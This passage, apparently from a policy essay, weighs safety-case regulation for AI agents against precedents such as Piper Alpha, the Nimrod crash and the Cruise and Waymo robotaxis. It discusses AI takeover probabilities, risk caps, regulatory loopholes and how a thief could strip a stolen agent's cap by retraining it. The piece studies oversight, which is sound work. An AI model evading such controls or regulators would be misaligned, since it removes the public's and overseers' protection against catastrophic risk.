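A developer could therefore sell a capped agent to satisfy regulators while using uncapped agents in its own research. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. State laws could close some of the gap on internal use, but Congress would have to close the military gap.

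### North Sea oil after Piper Alpha

Older industries show what happens when companies need a regulator to accept their safety case. One of the strictest of these regimes was introduced after a disaster at sea. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan also look to sectors such as nuclear energy and aviation for lessons about AI.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, started a pump that another shift had taken out of service. A safety valve was missing, and the workers in the control room didn't know. The resulting leak caught fire and exploded, and the fire grew as two neighbouring platforms continued to send oil towards it. The disaster killed 167 people, and 61 of those on the platform survived.

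A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations in 1990, and the government accepted all of them. Operators would have to identify the major hazards on each installation and show that they had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Responsibility for safety moved from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. From November 1995, no existing installation could operate without a safety case that the executive had accepted.

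Reported leaks of oil and gas fell from more than 200 a year in the mid-1990s to roughly 100 a year by the mid-2010s, and no fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed people on anything like the same scale. These improvements can't all be credited to safety cases, because other safety rules changed in the same period and oil and gas production fell by well over half from its 1999 peak.

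The regime did change the operators' incentives. A company that made its platform safer didn't have to worry that a rival in British waters would avoid the expense, because the rival needed an accepted safety case too. Today, a developer that makes its AI agent safer has no assurance that its rivals will take on the same expense.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

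Fuel had most likely leaked onto a very hot pipe. Engineers preparing the safety case had looked at the hazard but misjudged it. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ, hired as an independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly.

Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. But the Royal Air Force had added in-flight refuelling in 1982, during the Falklands War, so the earlier years of safe flying were poor evidence about the risk from refuelling.

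An argument from a demonstrator's record could fail in the same way. An engineer may have worked safely for 20 years, but an agent that imitates the engineer might run as a thousand copies at once on a payments network that didn't exist when that record began. Assessors would have to ask which parts of the record still apply.

The Nimrod case also shows why armed forces need an assessor outside their chain of command. The ministry wanted the aircraft in service, paid for the safety case and accepted it. After the review, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying more independently.

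### Waymo and Cruise

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because their software isn't limited to the ability of a human driver. Waymo and Cruise used safety cases internally. California didn't require them to submit a full one, but it did require permits, which it could suspend.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, citing the danger to the public and Cruise's failure to be open about the crash. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

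Waymo kept its permits and expanded. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025, its own researchers found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. Regulators and outside researchers can examine much of the crash data.

A rule requiring driverless cars to imitate good human drivers would probably have led to more deaths if it had kept Waymo at the human level. Where accidents are frequent enough to measure and each does limited harm, an uncapped agent can build up a safety record, and a safety case may then favour it. Even for driving, this evidence accumulates slowly. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars had a lower death rate.

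No developer can build up a record like that for catastrophes, because it can't let them happen in order to count them. Theorems about a capped agent would be most useful for these risks, if the developer could show that they apply to its product.

### A limit on assessed risk

In the same August 2026 proposals that discussed slowing American labs, Lifland and colleagues describe regulating AI companies by their estimated risk. Several outside organisations would have about as much access to each company as its employees do. They would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates, for example at 1% a month.

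Gan took the model's 18-month takeoff period and 75% chance of catastrophe from the worked example accompanying this proposal. In that example, the limit would reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Both percentages are judgements offered "for the sake of example", and no experiment or accident record supports them.

The total risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. If the limit slowed them enough to stretch the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and the government would have to lower the limit to roughly 0.6% to keep it at 40%. Lifland and colleagues admit that even 1% is an enormous risk. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition in aircraft is one in a billion per flight-hour.

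Still, this kind of rule would reward caution directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because that would lower each company's assessed risk. A strict design that checks many hypotheses before every decision could be such an algorithm. Its extra computing would be a disadvantage in an ordinary market, but under this rule the design might keep the company below the risk limit.

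But the limit would apply to everything a company does, which creates a loophole. If a capped product added only 0.1% a month to a company's assessed risk, the company could use the other 0.9% for research on uncapped agents. The company would then keep selling the capped agent partly because its low risk left room for research that would eventually replace it.

Westover, writing on the same group's blog in November, opposes relying on safety cases now. Blocking dangerous releases doesn't stop anyone from stealing a model or the methods behind it, and a thief could remove a stolen agent's cap by retraining it for results. Westover also expects commercial pressure and unclear standards to make safety cases a way to legitimize dangerous work. Westover prefers simpler limits, such as forbidding developers to use models made in the last six months for AI research. These would be easier to check,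 but they wouldn't make a capped agent more attractive to a bank.

### When a requirement would favour capped agents

An invented example shows what a safety-case requirement would have to include. A developer can build either a capped agent that would earn $30 million a year or an uncapped one that would earn $100 million a year. Independent assessors would accept the safety case for the capped agent 80% of the time and for the uncapped agent 20% of the time.

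| Situation | Capped agent's expected revenue | Uncapped agent's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessors can refuse either agent, and all rivals need a case | $24 million | $20 million |
| Assessors can only give advice | $30 million | $100 million |
| Assessors give in to pressure and accept 60% of uncapped cases | $24 million | $60 million |
| A rival that needs no case already sells an uncapped agent, cutting revenue to $10 million and $60 million | $8 million | $12 million |

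The developer builds the capped agent only in the first situation. Even there, the capped agent's advantage is small and depends on its safety case being easier to accept. Nobody can show that it is easier until someone has a workable design.

To be independent, assessors need their own access and an income that doesn't depend on the companies they assess. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE but still failed to check BAE's work. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and that a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Assessors also need to be competent. One who can't judge whether an approximation preserves a theorem's guarantee will probably fall back on ordinary tests, which may favour the more capable agent.

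The power to refuse has to work by default, so that a developer cannot release a model until the regulator accepts its safety case. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, the government's evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. An overworked agency would then let through the most complicated models, because they would take longest to check. In the North Sea, an operator without an accepted safety case had to stop.

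Safety-case requirements have to cover rivals that sell from abroad and small firms below a revenue threshold, and the standard mustn't loosen as rivals take more risk. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers judge whether a model's risk is acceptable either by comparing it with a fixed standard or by looking only at the risk it adds to what already exists. Under the second method, one uncapped agent on the market makes the next one easier to approve, because customers and criminals already have something similar. A capped agent would therefore keep its advantage only under a fixed standard.
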